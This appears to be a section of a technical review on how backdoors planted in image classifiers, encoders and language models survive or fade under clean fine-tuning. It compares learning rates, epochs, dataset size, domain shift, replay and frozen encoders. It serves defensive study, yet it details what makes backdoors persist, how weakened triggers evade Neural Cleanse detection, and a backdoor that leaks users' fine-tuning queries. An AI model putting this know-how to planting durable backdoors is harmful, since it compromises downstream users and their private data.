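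Training on clean data does erase a backdoor in one class of models. *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (Li, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the clean loss and the backdoor loss are both strongly convex, which means that each is shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point, and curves upward by at least some fixed amount in every direction.

The attacker trains on a mixture in which a share α of the data is poisoned, and ends at the weights θ_mix. Training on clean data alone would have ended at θ*. Li and colleagues first bound the distance between the two:

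‖θ_mix − θ*‖ ≤ α‖∇L_bd(θ*)‖ / (ασ_bd + (1 − α)σ_cl)

The constants σ_bd and σ_cl are the minimum curvatures of the two losses. The bound grows with α, the poisoned share. If the curvatures are equal, for instance, raising α from 1% to 10% makes the bound ten times as large.

The user then fine-tunes on clean data from the original distribution, with a learning rate that falls in proportion to 1/t at step t. The clean loss has only one lowest point, so the training approaches θ* from any starting weights, including poisoned ones. To come within a distance e of θ*, it needs at most about

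αγ_bd / (e(ασ_bd + (1 − α)σ_cl))

steps, where γ_bd limits how sharply the backdoor loss can curve. Getting twice as close takes twice as many steps, and heavier poisoning takes longer. Since this is an upper limit, the theorem does not say that every heavily poisoned model will actually be slower to recover. The proof also assumes that the poisoned model starts fairly far from θ*.

The theorem's guarantee depends on strong convexity, which rules out the case where clean data provide no information about the trigger. The toy classifier is an example of that case. When every clean input is (1, 0), the clean loss does not depend on the trigger weight. The loss is therefore flat in that direction and not strongly convex, so the theorem does not apply. Adding weight decay would restore the curvature and the guarantee.

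Deep networks have many such directions, so different settings of the weights can fit the same clean data equally well, and some of these settings include a backdoor. A released model with high clean accuracy may already be close to one of them, where the clean gradient is small and training changes the weights little. Li and colleagues found that extra epochs did little to remove the backdoor, and suggest that their networks may have become trapped in a local minimum, a point where the loss is lower than at nearby points but not the lowest overall.

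Their experimental results also differ from the theorem's prediction about the amount of poison. They planted three kinds of backdoor in small image networks, using handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, then updated the networks repeatedly on clean images that changed a little each time. They counted how many updates each backdoor's ASR stayed above 50%. With all three attacks on both datasets, as the poisoned share rose from zero, the backdoors lasted longer at first, then for fewer updates, and eventually for none.

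Li and colleagues don't explain the reversal. Heavy poisoning may damage the clean task, which would produce larger clean gradients and faster change, as in the toy classifier with (1, 0.2). This idea is plausible but untested, because they made sure normal accuracy was intact in their other experiments but didn't do so in this one. The changing images also depart from the theorem, which covers only data from the original distribution.

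They also found that larger or more visible triggers lasted longer, and that backdoors planted during the original training usually outlasted those planted in a later update. Both findings fit the idea of backdoor strength, which they did not measure.

### Backdoor removal as catastrophic forgetting

When a neural network learns a new task, it can abruptly lose its ability to do an old one, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Kurita and colleagues describe the loss of a backdoor during fine-tuning as an instance of this. The backdoor is the old task, and the user's clean data contains no examples of it.

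Zhu and colleagues use a definition that makes the comparison exact. Forgetting is the sum, over test inputs from the old task, of the squared change in the model's output:

Forgetting = Σ (f_after(x) − f_before(x))²

If the network is approximately linear in its weights, training changes each output by roughly the inner product of that output's gradient and the total change in the weights. Training on clean data therefore erases a backdoor only if it moves the weights far enough in directions that change the outputs on triggered inputs, which Luong and Chen argue ordinary LoRA tends not to do.

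Both earlier results fit this account. The first-order formula gives the forgetting caused by one step, including its sign, which is lost in the squared definition. The convex theorem covers the extreme case, in which the final weights no longer depend on the old task.

Forgetting is not selective, so useful abilities can disappear along with the backdoor. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) tested a backdoored CLIP model on two datasets that were not used in its clean fine-tuning. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy from 63.2% to 56.5% on SUN397, a set of scene photographs, and from 63.8% to 52.4% on CIFAR-100, which has small images in 100 classes. A user who trains harder to erase a possible backdoor may lose accuracy on other tasks, and will not notice unless they test the model on more than their own task.

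Zhu and colleagues define a backdoor as completely removed when the model's outputs match those of a clean model on both clean and triggered inputs. In the linear approximation, this requires training that pushes directly against the backdoor and is orthogonal to the clean task. Ordinary clean data fit this requirement poorly because their gradients follow the clean task and affect the backdoor only where the two overlap.

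Even defences designed to remove backdoors can leave them partly intact. Zhu and colleagues took models that such defences had apparently repaired and trained them for a few epochs on data containing a small number of poisoned examples. In most cases the attack success rate rose above 80%, while clean models given the same training largely resisted the attack.

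## How much do learning rate, epochs and dataset size matter?

In the first-order formula, the learning rate multiplies the effect that each clean step has on the backdoor. The number of epochs and the size of the dataset determine how many steps there are:

steps = epochs × examples / batch size

The batch size is the number of examples in each step. For example, training on 5,000 examples for three epochs with a batch size of 8 takes 1,875 steps.

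Experiments often change two things at once. For example, training on ten times as much data for the same number of epochs gives the model more varied examples but also ten times as many training steps.

| Change (all else equal) | Number of steps | Learning rate | Variety of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate | same | higher | same |
| More epochs | more | same | same |
| More data, same epochs | more | same | greater |
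| More data, same number of steps | same | same | greater |

### Learning rate

Sha and colleagues varied the learning rate while fine-tuning backdoored image classifiers on a clean copy of their original training data. At the lowest rate, the attack success rate was still high after 100 epochs. At 0.001 the backdoors faded gradually over the 100 epochs, and at 0.1 they disappeared within one epoch. The lowest rate appears to have been 0.0001, but Sha and colleagues also say it was the rate used in the original training, which they list as 0.001.

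The language model BERT shows the same pattern over a much narrower range of learning rates. Users normally fine-tune it at rates between 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁵. They usually use Adam, an optimizer that rescales each weight's gradient, so these rates aren't comparable with those for the image classifiers. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* tests several rates on SST-2 film reviews. Two older kinds of word-trigger backdoor still worked at 2 × 10⁻⁵ but began to weaken at 5 × 10⁻⁵, so two users who both choose a normal rate could get different results. At 7 × 10⁻⁵, fewer than half of the triggered reviews received the target label.

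In the same experiments, a clean BERT model fine-tuned at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ gave the target label to 8.9% of triggered reviews from the non-target class. Models with the older backdoors did so for 12% to 18% of these reviews, so the backdoors added only about 3 to 9 percentage points. A model with a backdoor planted in the early layers to resist fine-tuning still gave the target label to 51% to 57%.

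Whether a backdoor survives depends on which datasets the attacker and the user have, as well as on the learning rate. In spam-detection tests that all used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and three epochs, the older backdoors' success ranged from under 2% to 85% across different datasets.

The type of backdoor can matter just as much. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared eight backdoors in the same kind of image network, fine-tuning each network on clean images amounting to 5% of the CIFAR-10 data. The average ASR afterwards was 35%, but five backdoors had fallen to between 1% and 17%, while the other three were still between 75% and 96%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has more classes, the same three stayed above 91%, while the other four tested fell below 2%.

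Part of the difference may come from the damage a backdoor does to the clean task. Fine-tuning raised clean accuracy by 2 to 6 points in three of the eight CIFAR-10 networks, and all three lost most of their backdoor. This fits the toy classifier, in which a backdoor that interferes with clean inputs gives clean training more to correct. This damage can't be the whole explanation, because two other backdoors nearly disappeared even though clean accuracy fell slightly.

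### Survivability over repeated updates

Some owners keep updating a model as their data change. To study this, Li and colleagues trained each network on half of a dataset, then updated it 15 times on images from the other half. Before each update, they rotated the handwritten digits by another 4° or shifted the hue of the CIFAR-10 photographs a little further. Without updates, accuracy would have fallen from 99% to 46% on the digits and from 92% to 74% on the photographs.

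Their measure, survivability, is the number of updates after the poisoning stops for which the ASR stays above 50%, up to a maximum of 14. A survivability of 3 means that the ASR was above 50% through the third update but not the fourth. A backdoor with an ASR of 45% after the first update scores zero, so a score of zero does not mean that the backdoor is gone.

Raising the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.5 reduced survivability to zero for all three kinds of backdoor on both datasets. But after 15 updates, the higher rate left accuracy at 91% instead of 99% on the digits and 60% instead of 92% on the photographs. Li and colleagues chose 0.01 as their default because it gave the best clean accuracy, and at that rate the backdoors faded only gradually. A user who tunes the learning rate for accuracy alone may therefore pick one that preserves a backdoor.

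#### Schedules that raise and then lower the rate

Changing the learning rate during training avoids most of this trade-off. In each update, Li and colleagues raised the rate steadily from zero to 0.5 and then lowered it back to zero. In most cases survivability was zero, and accuracy after all 15 updates was still 99% on the digits and 91% on the photographs. This probably works because the large steps disrupt the backdoor and the small ones at the end restore accuracy on the clean task.

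The schedule also made the amount of poisoned data matter much less. With a constant learning rate, the backdoors' survivability first rose and then fell as the share of poisoned data grew. With the schedule, the backdoors generally did not last beyond one update, whatever the share.

Sha and colleagues propose a similar schedule called super-fine-tuning. The learning rate repeatedly climbs from 0.0003 to 0.1 and drops back, and after about ten epochs the peak falls to 0.001. They tested it on a CIFAR-10 classifier with a backdoor triggered by a faint image blended into the input. After 100 epochs of ordinary fine-tuning, the ASR was still 97.8%. Super-fine-tuning cut it to about 8%, with 93.7% clean accuracy. Chance would give about 10% with ten classes, so the backdoor had little or no remaining effect.

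A fine-tuned model can relearn its backdoor quickly, like the repaired models that Zhu and colleagues tested. In one case, fine-tuning had cut the ASR of a sticker-type backdoor from 95.4% to 7.3%. When Sha and colleagues then trained the model on poisoned data, the ASR returned to 93.5% within two epochs, whereas planting the same backdoor in a clean model took seven.

Partial removal can also make a backdoor harder to find. Li and colleagues tried Neural Cleanse, a detection method that searches for a small change to the input that pushes every image into one class. It scores each model, and anything above 2 indicates a backdoor. The backdoored CIFAR-10 models averaged between 2.4 and 3.4 before any update and between 0.9 and 1.5 afterwards, so the method no longer detected them. It looks for changes that work almost every time, and a weakened trigger works less often. When Li and colleagues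 lowered the required success rate to 50%, clean models also scored above 2.

### Epochs

Extra epochs have much less effect than a higher learning rate. Li and colleagues increased the training in each update from 5 epochs to 20, which slightly shortened backdoor survival in most cases.

The transfer experiments of Sha and colleagues show how early most of the change happens. They planted backdoors in classifiers for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, replaced the last layer, and fine-tuned the whole network on CIFAR-10 or on traffic signs. For a sticker-type backdoor moved to CIFAR-10, the ASR developed as follows:

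| Training on CIFAR-10 | ASR |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 94.5% |
| 1 epoch | 37.8% |
| 20 epochs | about 20% |
| 100 epochs | 22.1% |
| Super-fine-tuning, 3 epochs | 9.6% |

The last 80 epochs of ordinary fine-tuning did not reduce the ASR, while three epochs with a higher peak learning rate reduced it to about chance level.

Text classifiers behave in a similar way. In *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021) planted a backdoor that gives every triggered text the same internal representation, so that a classifier built on the model will give them all the same label. They measured the backdoor's strength by the average number of times they had to insert a trigger to change the model's answer, with more insertions meaning a weaker backdoor. They planted nine triggers in one BERT model and fine-tuned it on Amazon reviews for 25 epochs. Most triggers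 weakened somewhat in the early epochs and then levelled off, and none came close to being forgotten. Clean accuracy passed 94% in the first epoch and hardly changed after that.

Shen and colleagues explain that further epochs add no new information once the model has converged. The gradients from clean data are also small by then, so more training is fairly unlikely to remove a backdoor that has survived that long.

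A larger and more recent model gives a similar result. Zhan and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter agent for 3,000 steps on 5,000 examples, or nearly five epochs, which lowered the ASR from 100% to 20%. Another 3,100 steps on the same examples lowered it only to 17%, a difference of three test prompts. (They planted the backdoor by training the full model, but their description of the clean training does not specify which weights it changed.)

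#### When more epochs strengthen a backdoor

Longer clean training helps the attacker with some target behaviours. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, planted a backdoor that makes a language model reveal the user's fine-tuning data. They tested models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The main experiments probably updated all the weights, since the paper treats LoRA as a separate case. After a model was fine-tuned on 5,000 private examples, the attacker could recover up to 76.3% of the users' queries word for word without knowing anything about the dataset. In one comparison on a 7-billion-parameter model, the attacker recovered 39.6% of the queries with the backdoor and 9.1% without it.

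Zhang and colleagues considered longer fine-tuning as a defence against a backdoor that leaks fine-tuning queries, and found that it can make the leak worse. The training method they studied, a default in several popular software packages, teaches the model to predict the queries as well as the answers. More epochs make the model remember the queries better, and the backdoor lets the attacker retrieve what it remembers. Other backdoors have a fixed target, such as a wrong label or a malicious command, which clean data do not teach.

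### Dataset size

Shen and colleagues found the clearest effect of dataset size when they fine-tuned the same backdoored BERT model on between 1,000 and 512,000 Amazon reviews. Among the small datasets, size made little difference to how well most triggers worked. At 128,000 reviews some triggers had largely stopped working, and at 512,000 the attack no longer worked. Most of the classification datasets they found on Hugging Face had fewer than 100,000 examples, so a typical user would not have enough data to remove the backdoor this way.

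The individual results are noisy. With 8,000 reviews, one trigger needed nearly twice as many insertions as another, but with 16,000 it needed fewer. Shen and colleagues suggest that different samples of reviews push the weights in different directions.

#### More examples or more steps?

Shen and colleagues attribute the effect of larger datasets to the new information in them. But if they kept the number of epochs and the batch size fixed, training on 512,000 reviews also took 64 times as many steps as training on 8,000. Their epoch experiment helps to separate the two explanations, because most of the triggers survived when it added steps without adding data. However, 25 epochs may have been too few for a fair comparison, since a user with 8,000 reviews would need 64 epochs to match the number of steps in one pass through 512,000.

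An experiment by Sha and colleagues suggests that variety is not always necessary. When they applied super-fine-tuning with only 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images, the ASR of the blended-image backdoor fell to 4.4%, but with 10% it stayed at 95.4%. A higher learning rate could make up for the missing data. On CIFAR-100, again with 10% of the images, raising the peak rate from 0.1 to 0.3 lowered the ASR of the same kind of backdoor from 98.8% to 0.4%. The small dataset was therefore varied enough to remove the backdoor, and the lower rate had probably not moved the weights far enough. However, the higher peak reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.9% to 88.1%.

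In Zhan and colleagues' agent, by contrast, training for 3,100 steps on 4,871 new examples lowered the ASR from 17% to 2% with an unchanged learning rate. The earlier continuation on the old data used the same batch size and number of steps but lowered the ASR by only three points.

This comes close to testing variety alone, but the old examples recorded successful attempts to fix software bugs, while the new ones recorded failed attempts at other tasks. Learning from failures may have changed the agent's behaviour more than new successes would have. Zhan and colleagues also did not check whether the agent could still do its job afterwards, so some of the drop could come from a general loss of ability. They caution that the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data's novelty.

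The image and agent results are compatible if a backdoor's survival depends on how far training moves the weights in directions that affect it. A higher learning rate lengthens each step, and unfamiliar examples produce larger errors, which give the model more to learn. Repeating familiar examples at a low rate should therefore move the weights less. A researcher could test this by training copies of one backdoored model for the same number of steps, some on a small dataset that repeats and others on a large one that doesn't, and measuring how far the weights move in each. Running the test at several learning rates would show whether variety has an effect separate from the learning rate's.

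#### What the data contain

Li and colleagues kept the amount of data the same but made the images drift faster, with bigger changes in rotation, brightness, hue or saturation between updates. The backdoors disappeared sooner. They attribute the faster forgetting to the model learning more unfamiliar features. But less familiar images also produce larger gradients, so the weights probably moved further even at the same learning rate.

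Kurita and colleagues expected a trigger to fade faster if the word is common in the user's data, because ordinary training would overwrite its effect. Shen and colleagues tested this by using nine everyday words as triggers and fine-tuning the model on 8,000 reviews. The most common word appeared 40,124 times, yet it still changed the model's answer after an average of 1.7 insertions. The rarest, with 128 appearances, needed 3.5. This test favors common words because most reviews already contain several copies and the model responds to the total.

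A trigger word's relevance to the task mattered more than its frequency. The most common positive opinion word needed 8.4 insertions and the most common negative one 14.8, while three neutral words needed between 2.1 and 4.3. To learn to judge reviews, a model has to adjust how it handles opinion words, which also disturbs any backdoor attached to them. It doesn't have to change how it handles a neutral word, however many reviews contain it.

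## Does it matter how far the new data lie from the poisoned data?

Distance matters, but more distant data don't always erase more of a backdoor. In most tests of full fine-tuning on text, data from a new domain removed more of the backdoor than the attacker's own dataset did. With images, a related dataset left one backdoor working, but clean copies of the images the attacker had poisoned erased it completely.

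The user's data can differ from the attacker's in three ways:

- They can be new examples from the same source, such as other film reviews from the same website.
- They can come from a new domain but serve the same task. The attacker might sort restaurant reviews into positive and negative, and the user film reviews.
- They can belong to a new task with different labels or none, as when the attacker poisons film reviews and the user trains the model to write code.

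Some experiments also include a zero point, where the attacker and the user have the same dataset.

### Two opposed predictions

Distant data might erase more of the backdoor, because unfamiliar examples tend to move the weights further. Li and colleagues saw faster forgetting when their images drifted faster, which fits this prediction. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* cites another finding that fits, from research on continual learning (training one model on a series of tasks), that a model forgets an old task less when the new one resembles it.

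Distant data might also erase less of the backdoor, because they activate fewer of the units that the trigger relies on. For example, a model can probably learn arithmetic without changing how it handles a rare word in a film review.

Both effects appear in the first-order formula. If φ is the angle between the clean gradient and the backdoor gradient, one clean step changes the backdoor loss by about

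−η ‖G_bd‖ ‖G_cl‖ cos φ

Unfamiliar data make the clean gradient G_cl longer, but a smaller overlap brings cos φ closer to zero. Suppose nearby data give a gradient of length 1 and a cosine of −0.1. Distant data that give a gradient of length 4 and a cosine of −0.05 would erode the backdoor twice as fast. If the cosine were −0.01 instead, they would erode it less than half as fast. The formula doesn't determine which effect is larger, so that has to be tested by experiment.

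### A new domain for the same task

Zhao and colleagues compare an attacker who has the user's dataset and training details ("full data knowledge") with one who knows only the task and uses surrogate data ("full task knowledge"). IMDb was the surrogate for SST-2, which also consists of film reviews, while another collection of film reviews was the surrogate for CR, a set of customer reviews.

The experiments covered three language models with three triggers each. After full fine-tuning on SST-2, the attack success rate (ASR) averaged 66% when the attacker had used the same dataset and 43% when the attacker had used IMDb. On CR, the averages were 78% and 66%. Using the same dataset gave a higher ASR in 15 of the 18 comparisons. The largest gap was for LLaMA with a fixed sentence as the trigger (99.7% against 14.2%). The clearest exception was BERT with a single-word trigger on SST-2, where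 the backdoor from IMDb survived better (78% against 46%).

Zhao and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning is less likely to overwrite the poisoning when the data have not shifted. Their results mostly support this, but in the unshifted case the attacker had already trained the model on the user's dataset. The model had little left to learn from that dataset, so the clean gradients were small. The comparison is therefore between a new domain and no new data at all, and we can infer little from it about new examples from the same source.

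Kurita and colleagues made a similar comparison with BERT, and their results depend heavily on the user's learning rate and batch size. The table shows their results for backdoors that were not prepared to survive fine-tuning. The gentle setting uses a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ with 32 examples per batch. The harder setting uses 5 × 10⁻⁵ with 8 examples per batch, so it takes larger steps and four times as many of them per epoch.

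| Attacker's data | Triggered negative reviews labelled positive, gentle setting | Same, harder setting | Clean accuracy, harder setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (same as the user's) | 100% | 39.5% | 89.5% |
| Yelp | 100% | 25.5% | 87.0% |
| Amazon | 100% | 14.7% | 82.3% |
| IMDb | 14.5% | 10.3% | 76.6% |
| No backdoor | 4.2% | 6.3% | 90.9% |

In the gentle setting, the attack appears to work as well with Yelp and Amazon as with the user's own dataset, SST-2, because all three reach the maximum. In the harder setting their results differ, and the attack works less well with every new domain than with SST-2.

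Subject matter predicts this distance poorly. IMDb and SST-2 both contain opinions about films, yet the backdoor from IMDb survived least well. Length may be part of the reason, since IMDb has full reviews and SST-2 examples average about 11 words.

The order in the table also matches clean accuracy exactly. The lower the accuracy after fine-tuning, the less of the backdoor survived. Poisoning with ill-matched data may have damaged the model more, which would also speed up the erasure. If so, part of the apparent effect of distance comes from a badly made backdoor.

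Results on other tasks are less clear. In the gentle setting, the plain backdoor in a toxic-post detector succeeded on 99% of triggered toxic posts when the attacker used the user's own dataset, and on 74% and 80% with two surrogate datasets. In the harder setting, the rates were 57%, 57% and 50%, so having the same data gave almost no advantage.

For spam, plain poisoning reached 97% with either kind of data, but the classifier's F1 score on clean email, averaged over the two classes, fell from 99 to 41. A classifier can score that low by labeling nearly everything legitimate, so the 97% is not evidence of a working backdoor.

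### Related images and exact copies

The image experiments of Jin and colleagues showed no sign that a moderate change of domain weakened the backdoor. They planted it using RESISC, a 45-class dataset of scenes photographed from above, with "parking lot" as the target class. ResNet-50 encoders fine-tuned on other RESISC images had an average ASR of 87%, while those fine-tuned on UC Merced, which also has a parking-lot class, had an average of 94%. For CLIP encoders, the figures were 60% and 61%. UC Merced has fewer classes, which raises the ASR slightly by chance.

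By three measures of distance between image representations, UC Merced was 2.7 to 11 times as far from RESISC as the two halves of RESISC were from each other. But Jin and colleagues designed this backdoor to survive fine-tuning, so an ordinary one might have weakened more.

They also tested what happens when the user's data include 919 clean copies of the poisoned images, with their correct labels.

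| Share of poisoned images that the user also has | Flip rate after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| None | 99.6% |
| 25% | 46% |
| 50% | 49% |
| 75% | 6% |
| All | 0% |

The results at 25% and 50% varied so much between runs that the averages mean little, but the full set of copies erased the backdoor every time. The copies are as close to the poisoned data as possible, and they erased more of the backdoor than any other data tested.

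This seems to contradict the text experiments, in which the backdoor survived best when the user had the attacker's dataset. The triggers may explain the difference. Jin and colleagues use a faint pattern spread over the whole image, so a poisoned image and its clean copy are nearly identical to the network. A network trained to label the poisoned image a parking lot may partly learn to give the clean copy that label too. Training on the clean copy with its correct label then produces a large error, and reducing that error works directly against the backdoor. An inserted word is much easier to separate from the rest of a sentence. Zhao and colleagues' poisoned examples also kept their correct labels, so the labels on clean copies would not have conflicted with them.

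### When the trigger fails before any new training

A larger change of visual style stopped the same attack completely. Jin and colleagues planted a backdoor using SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, then fine-tuned the model on either SVHN or MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Both datasets have the same ten labels, so only the style of the images changes. The results are averages over five runs.

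| User's training data | Test images | Clean accuracy | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | SVHN | 97.4% | 45.2% |
| SVHN | MNIST | 89.2% | 1.07% |
| MNIST | MNIST | 99.4% | 0.04% |

It would be easy to read the drop from 45.2% to 0.04% as proof that training on distant data erases a backdoor. But the middle row shows that nearly all the drop happened without any training on MNIST. The models in the first two rows are the same, and their trigger simply did not work on handwritten digits. (The SVHN images used for fine-tuning included some that the attacker had used, so the first row only confirms that the backdoor works in its own domain.)

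The experiment does not show whether MNIST training erased the link between trigger and target. A researcher would have to test the MNIST-trained models on triggered house numbers to find out. If the trigger still worked there, a model that is safe on handwritten digits would still be compromised on photographs, which could matter if someone later reused it for a different purpose.

Smaller changes in the test images weaken the attack less. On the Camelyon17 tissue images, fine-tuned ResNet-50 models had an ASR of 98% on images from the hospitals used for training and 92% on images from a new hospital. When Jin and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to the UC Merced images, the ASR fell faster than accuracy. At one noise level, the models still classified 74% of images correctly, but the ASR had dropped from 94% to 36%.

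### A new task

One of Zhao and colleagues' comparisons changes the task, although they group it with the changes of domain. For CoLA, which is about grammar, their surrogate was SST-2, which is about opinions. The two inserted triggers stayed close to 100% ASR in both settings, so only the trigger that rewrites the sentence structure is informative. The change of task made that trigger much less effective. After full fine-tuning, its ASR fell from 86% to 24% for BERT, from 79% to 30% for RoBERTa and from 100% to 61% for LLaMA when the attacker had used SST-2 instead of CoLA.

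*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* tests a much larger change. The researchers used SST-2 to plant backdoors that make small language models answer triggered prompts with a fixed refusal. They then fine-tuned the models, first on clean SST-2 reviews and then on coding and arithmetic problems. The table shows the ASR for a plain backdoor and for one whose trigger the attacker tuned to make the backdoor easier to learn.

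| Model | Trigger | On release | After clean reviews | After coding and arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | plain | 100% | 70% | under 30% |
| LLaMA 3.2, 1 billion | plain | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | plain | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | tuned | 100% | 91% | 15% |
| LLaMA 3.2, 1 billion | tuned | 100% | 77% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | tuned | 100% | 4% | 17% |

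All six backdoors ended with an ASR below 30%, but the distant tasks did not cause all of the decline. In three cases the reviews, which come from the attacker's own dataset, had already reduced the ASR to 4% or less. The last stage also mixed clean SST-2 reviews with the new problems, so nearby data may have contributed to the falls from 91% to 15% and from 77% to 29%. In the last row, the ASR rose.

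A third kind of backdoor, which the attacker writes directly into the weights, seemed to survive in every case, with an ASR between 48% and 55% after both stages. The researchers followed that attack's original setup instead of using the refusal as the target. If the target was one of the two sentiment labels, these figures may be no better than chance. The study doesn't report a clean model's ASR for comparison.

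### Why protecting old abilities also protects backdoors

Users who train a model on a new task often want it to stay good at the old one, so they may replay some of the old data during training or freeze some of the weights. The same study tested both methods on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, using a backdoor designed to persist. The backdoor's ASR was 100% before the model learned coding and arithmetic.

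| Training on the new tasks | ASR | Accuracy on reviews | Arithmetic | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, no replay | 67% | 81% | 46% | 46% |
| All weights, with SST-2 replay | 100% | 88% | 41% | 46% |
| Some weights frozen | 100% | 95% | 58% | 10% |

Without replay, the model lost part of the backdoor and 13 points of accuracy on reviews. Both methods preserved more of the old ability but also kept the whole backdoor.

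Freezing weights preserves the backdoor because frozen weights keep their contribution to every behaviour, including unwanted ones. Freezing may also have preserved the backdoor by limiting what the model learned, since accuracy on coding was only 10%.

Replay is more selective. If ρ is the weight given to the replayed data, each step changes the backdoor loss by about

−η (G_bd · G_new + ρ G_bd · G_old)

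The attacker chose the trigger so that the backdoor's gradient would align with the old task's. This should make the second inner product positive, in which case every replayed review helps repair the damage the new task does to the backdoor. For an ordinary backdoor, the second inner product may well be negative, and replay would then speed up the erasure. Consistent with this, the plain backdoors in the earlier table disappeared despite replay, but the researchers did not train those models without replay for comparison.

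The drop to 67% is also based on a single reported figure. When the researchers reversed the stages, so that the model learned coding and arithmetic before the clean reviews, the ASR was 99% after the new tasks and 98% at the end. They don't specify whether the reversed version used replay. The model had 90% accuracy on reviews after the first reversed stage, which suggests it had forgotten much less.

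### When the target label no longer exists

A backdoor in a classifier also needs a class to assign triggered inputs to. A user with new labels replaces the last layer, which removes the weights for the attacker's target label. The encoder may still give triggered inputs a particular representation, h. The new classifier gives each class k a score v_k · h, where v_k is the vector of weights it has learned for that class, and picks the class with the highest score.

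Suppose h resembles the representation of a parking lot. If the new task has a parking-lot class, clean training teaches the classifier to connect such representations with that label, which restores the link between the trigger and a label. Jin and colleagues therefore chose a class that appears in both of their aerial datasets, and they don't claim that the attack transfers to unrelated tasks. If the new task has no such class, the classifier may assign all triggered images to whichever class scores highest, or it may scatter them across several classes.

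The ASR for the original label is meaningless in that case, but the trigger may still change the model's answers. A tester should therefore compare the predicted labels with and without the trigger to see whether any label becomes much more common.

This problem doesn't affect backdoors that produce text, because a language model can still write a refusal or a command no matter what task it has learned since. In the continual fine-tuning study, the persistent backdoor kept an ASR of 100% when the user moved from SST-2, which has two sentiment labels, to SST-5, which has five.

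## What survives when the encoder is frozen and only a classifier is trained?

A backdoor in an image encoder usually survives intact when the user freezes the encoder, because training never changes the weights that contain it. The new classifier determines which label the trigger produces, and in most tests this is the label the attacker wanted.

### How freezing preserves a backdoor

In *BadEncoder*, the attacker picks a reference image of the target class, such as a photograph of a truck, and alters the encoder so that any image with the trigger gets almost the same representation as the reference image, while clean images keep roughly their normal representations. *The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the same aim in current attacks, which move triggered images into the target class's cluster of representations.

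A user who freezes such an encoder completes the attack without knowing it:

1. The user runs clean images through the encoder and collects their representations. None of the images contains the trigger.
2. Training fits the classifier to the representations, and the gradient stops there. In the first-order formula, the encoder's weights contribute nothing to the change in the backdoor loss, whatever the learning rate or the number of epochs.
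3. The classifier learns to label truck-like representations "truck", normally including that of the reference photograph.
4. The attacker later adds the trigger to a picture of a dog. The encoder gives it nearly the same representation as the reference photograph, so the classifier labels it "truck".

For a linear classifier, it is possible to work out how close the two representations have to be. As before, each class k has a score v_k · h, now with a learned offset b_k added. Suppose that the reference photograph gives the target class t a lead of m over class k. If a triggered image's representation differs from the photograph's by e, its lead is m + (v_t − v_k) · e. The target class is certain to stay ahead of class k as long as

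‖e‖ < m / ‖v_t − v_k‖

For example, with a lead of 4 and a weight difference of length 2, the triggered image can be anywhere within a distance of 2. Training can change this distance but not the positions of the triggered images.

Measured ASRs are close to 100%. *BadEncoder* used an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10 and trained a classifier on STL-10, which also has ten classes of photographs. The ASR was 99.73%, compared with 10.38% for a clean encoder, which is roughly chance level. Clean accuracy was 76% with either encoder. The classifier had two hidden layers, so this was not strictly linear probing, but the same argument applies. Training the classifier for 500 epochs gave no protection.

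Across six combinations of encoder and task, the attack success rate was between 95% and 99.7%. The two figures for house numbers overstate the backdoor's effect, because classifiers on a clean encoder already assigned 38% and 46% of triggered images to the target digit, which is the most common digit in the dataset.

One backdoored encoder can compromise many users. When the attacker planted three triggers for three different tasks in one encoder, each had an ASR of at least 93%. The backdoor can also affect models other than classifiers. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025), the attacker alters only the vision encoder, but the backdoor also affects language models that use it to process images.

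### What the classifier must do for the attack to work

The attack depends on the classifier giving the reference image the target label. *BadEncoder* tested this with three photographs of trucks, using each one to build a separate backdoor. The attack success rate (ASR) was 99.7% with the first photograph, 11.6% with the second and 0.2% with the third. The classifier had recognised the first truck and mislabelled the other two. An attacker can reduce the risk of failure by using several reference images, since the classifier needs to label only one of them correctly. With all three photographs, the ASR was 99.2%.

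The trigger still affected the classifier's predictions, even though the ASR was only 0.2%. About a tenth of the test images show trucks, so a trigger with no effect would have left the ASR near 10%. A rate close to zero means that the trigger made the classifier mislabel even real trucks. The encoder probably still gave all triggered images similar representations, which the classifier mapped to some other label.

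This may explain an odd result from Sha and colleagues. They moved a backdoored encoder from STL-10 to CIFAR-10 and kept it frozen, but the ASR was only 0.2%. They conclude that the attack is unstable across datasets, yet *BadEncoder* reports 98.5% for the same pair. Each study trained its own encoder and classifier, so the reference image may have been classified correctly in only one of them. If Sha and colleagues counted all triggered test images, the ASR should have been about 10% even if the trigger had no effect. A rate of 0.2% would then suggest that the trigger was still changing the predictions, so the result is weak evidence that a frozen encoder can lose its backdoor.

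### Training the encoder as well

Sha and colleagues adapted a backdoored CIFAR-10 encoder to STL-10 in two ways, using the same learning rate. The attack success rate was 99.8% with the encoder frozen and 12.7% after one epoch of full training, so the difference must come from which weights they trained. *BadEncoder* measured 10.4% for a clean encoder on this task, which is close to 12.7%, so little of the backdoor's effect remained after full training.

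*Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition* (2023) reports a similar effect for networks that users adapt to find and outline objects in images. The paper says that full fine-tuning on the user's own data could remove the backdoors, but also, more cautiously, that it may weaken them "to some extent".

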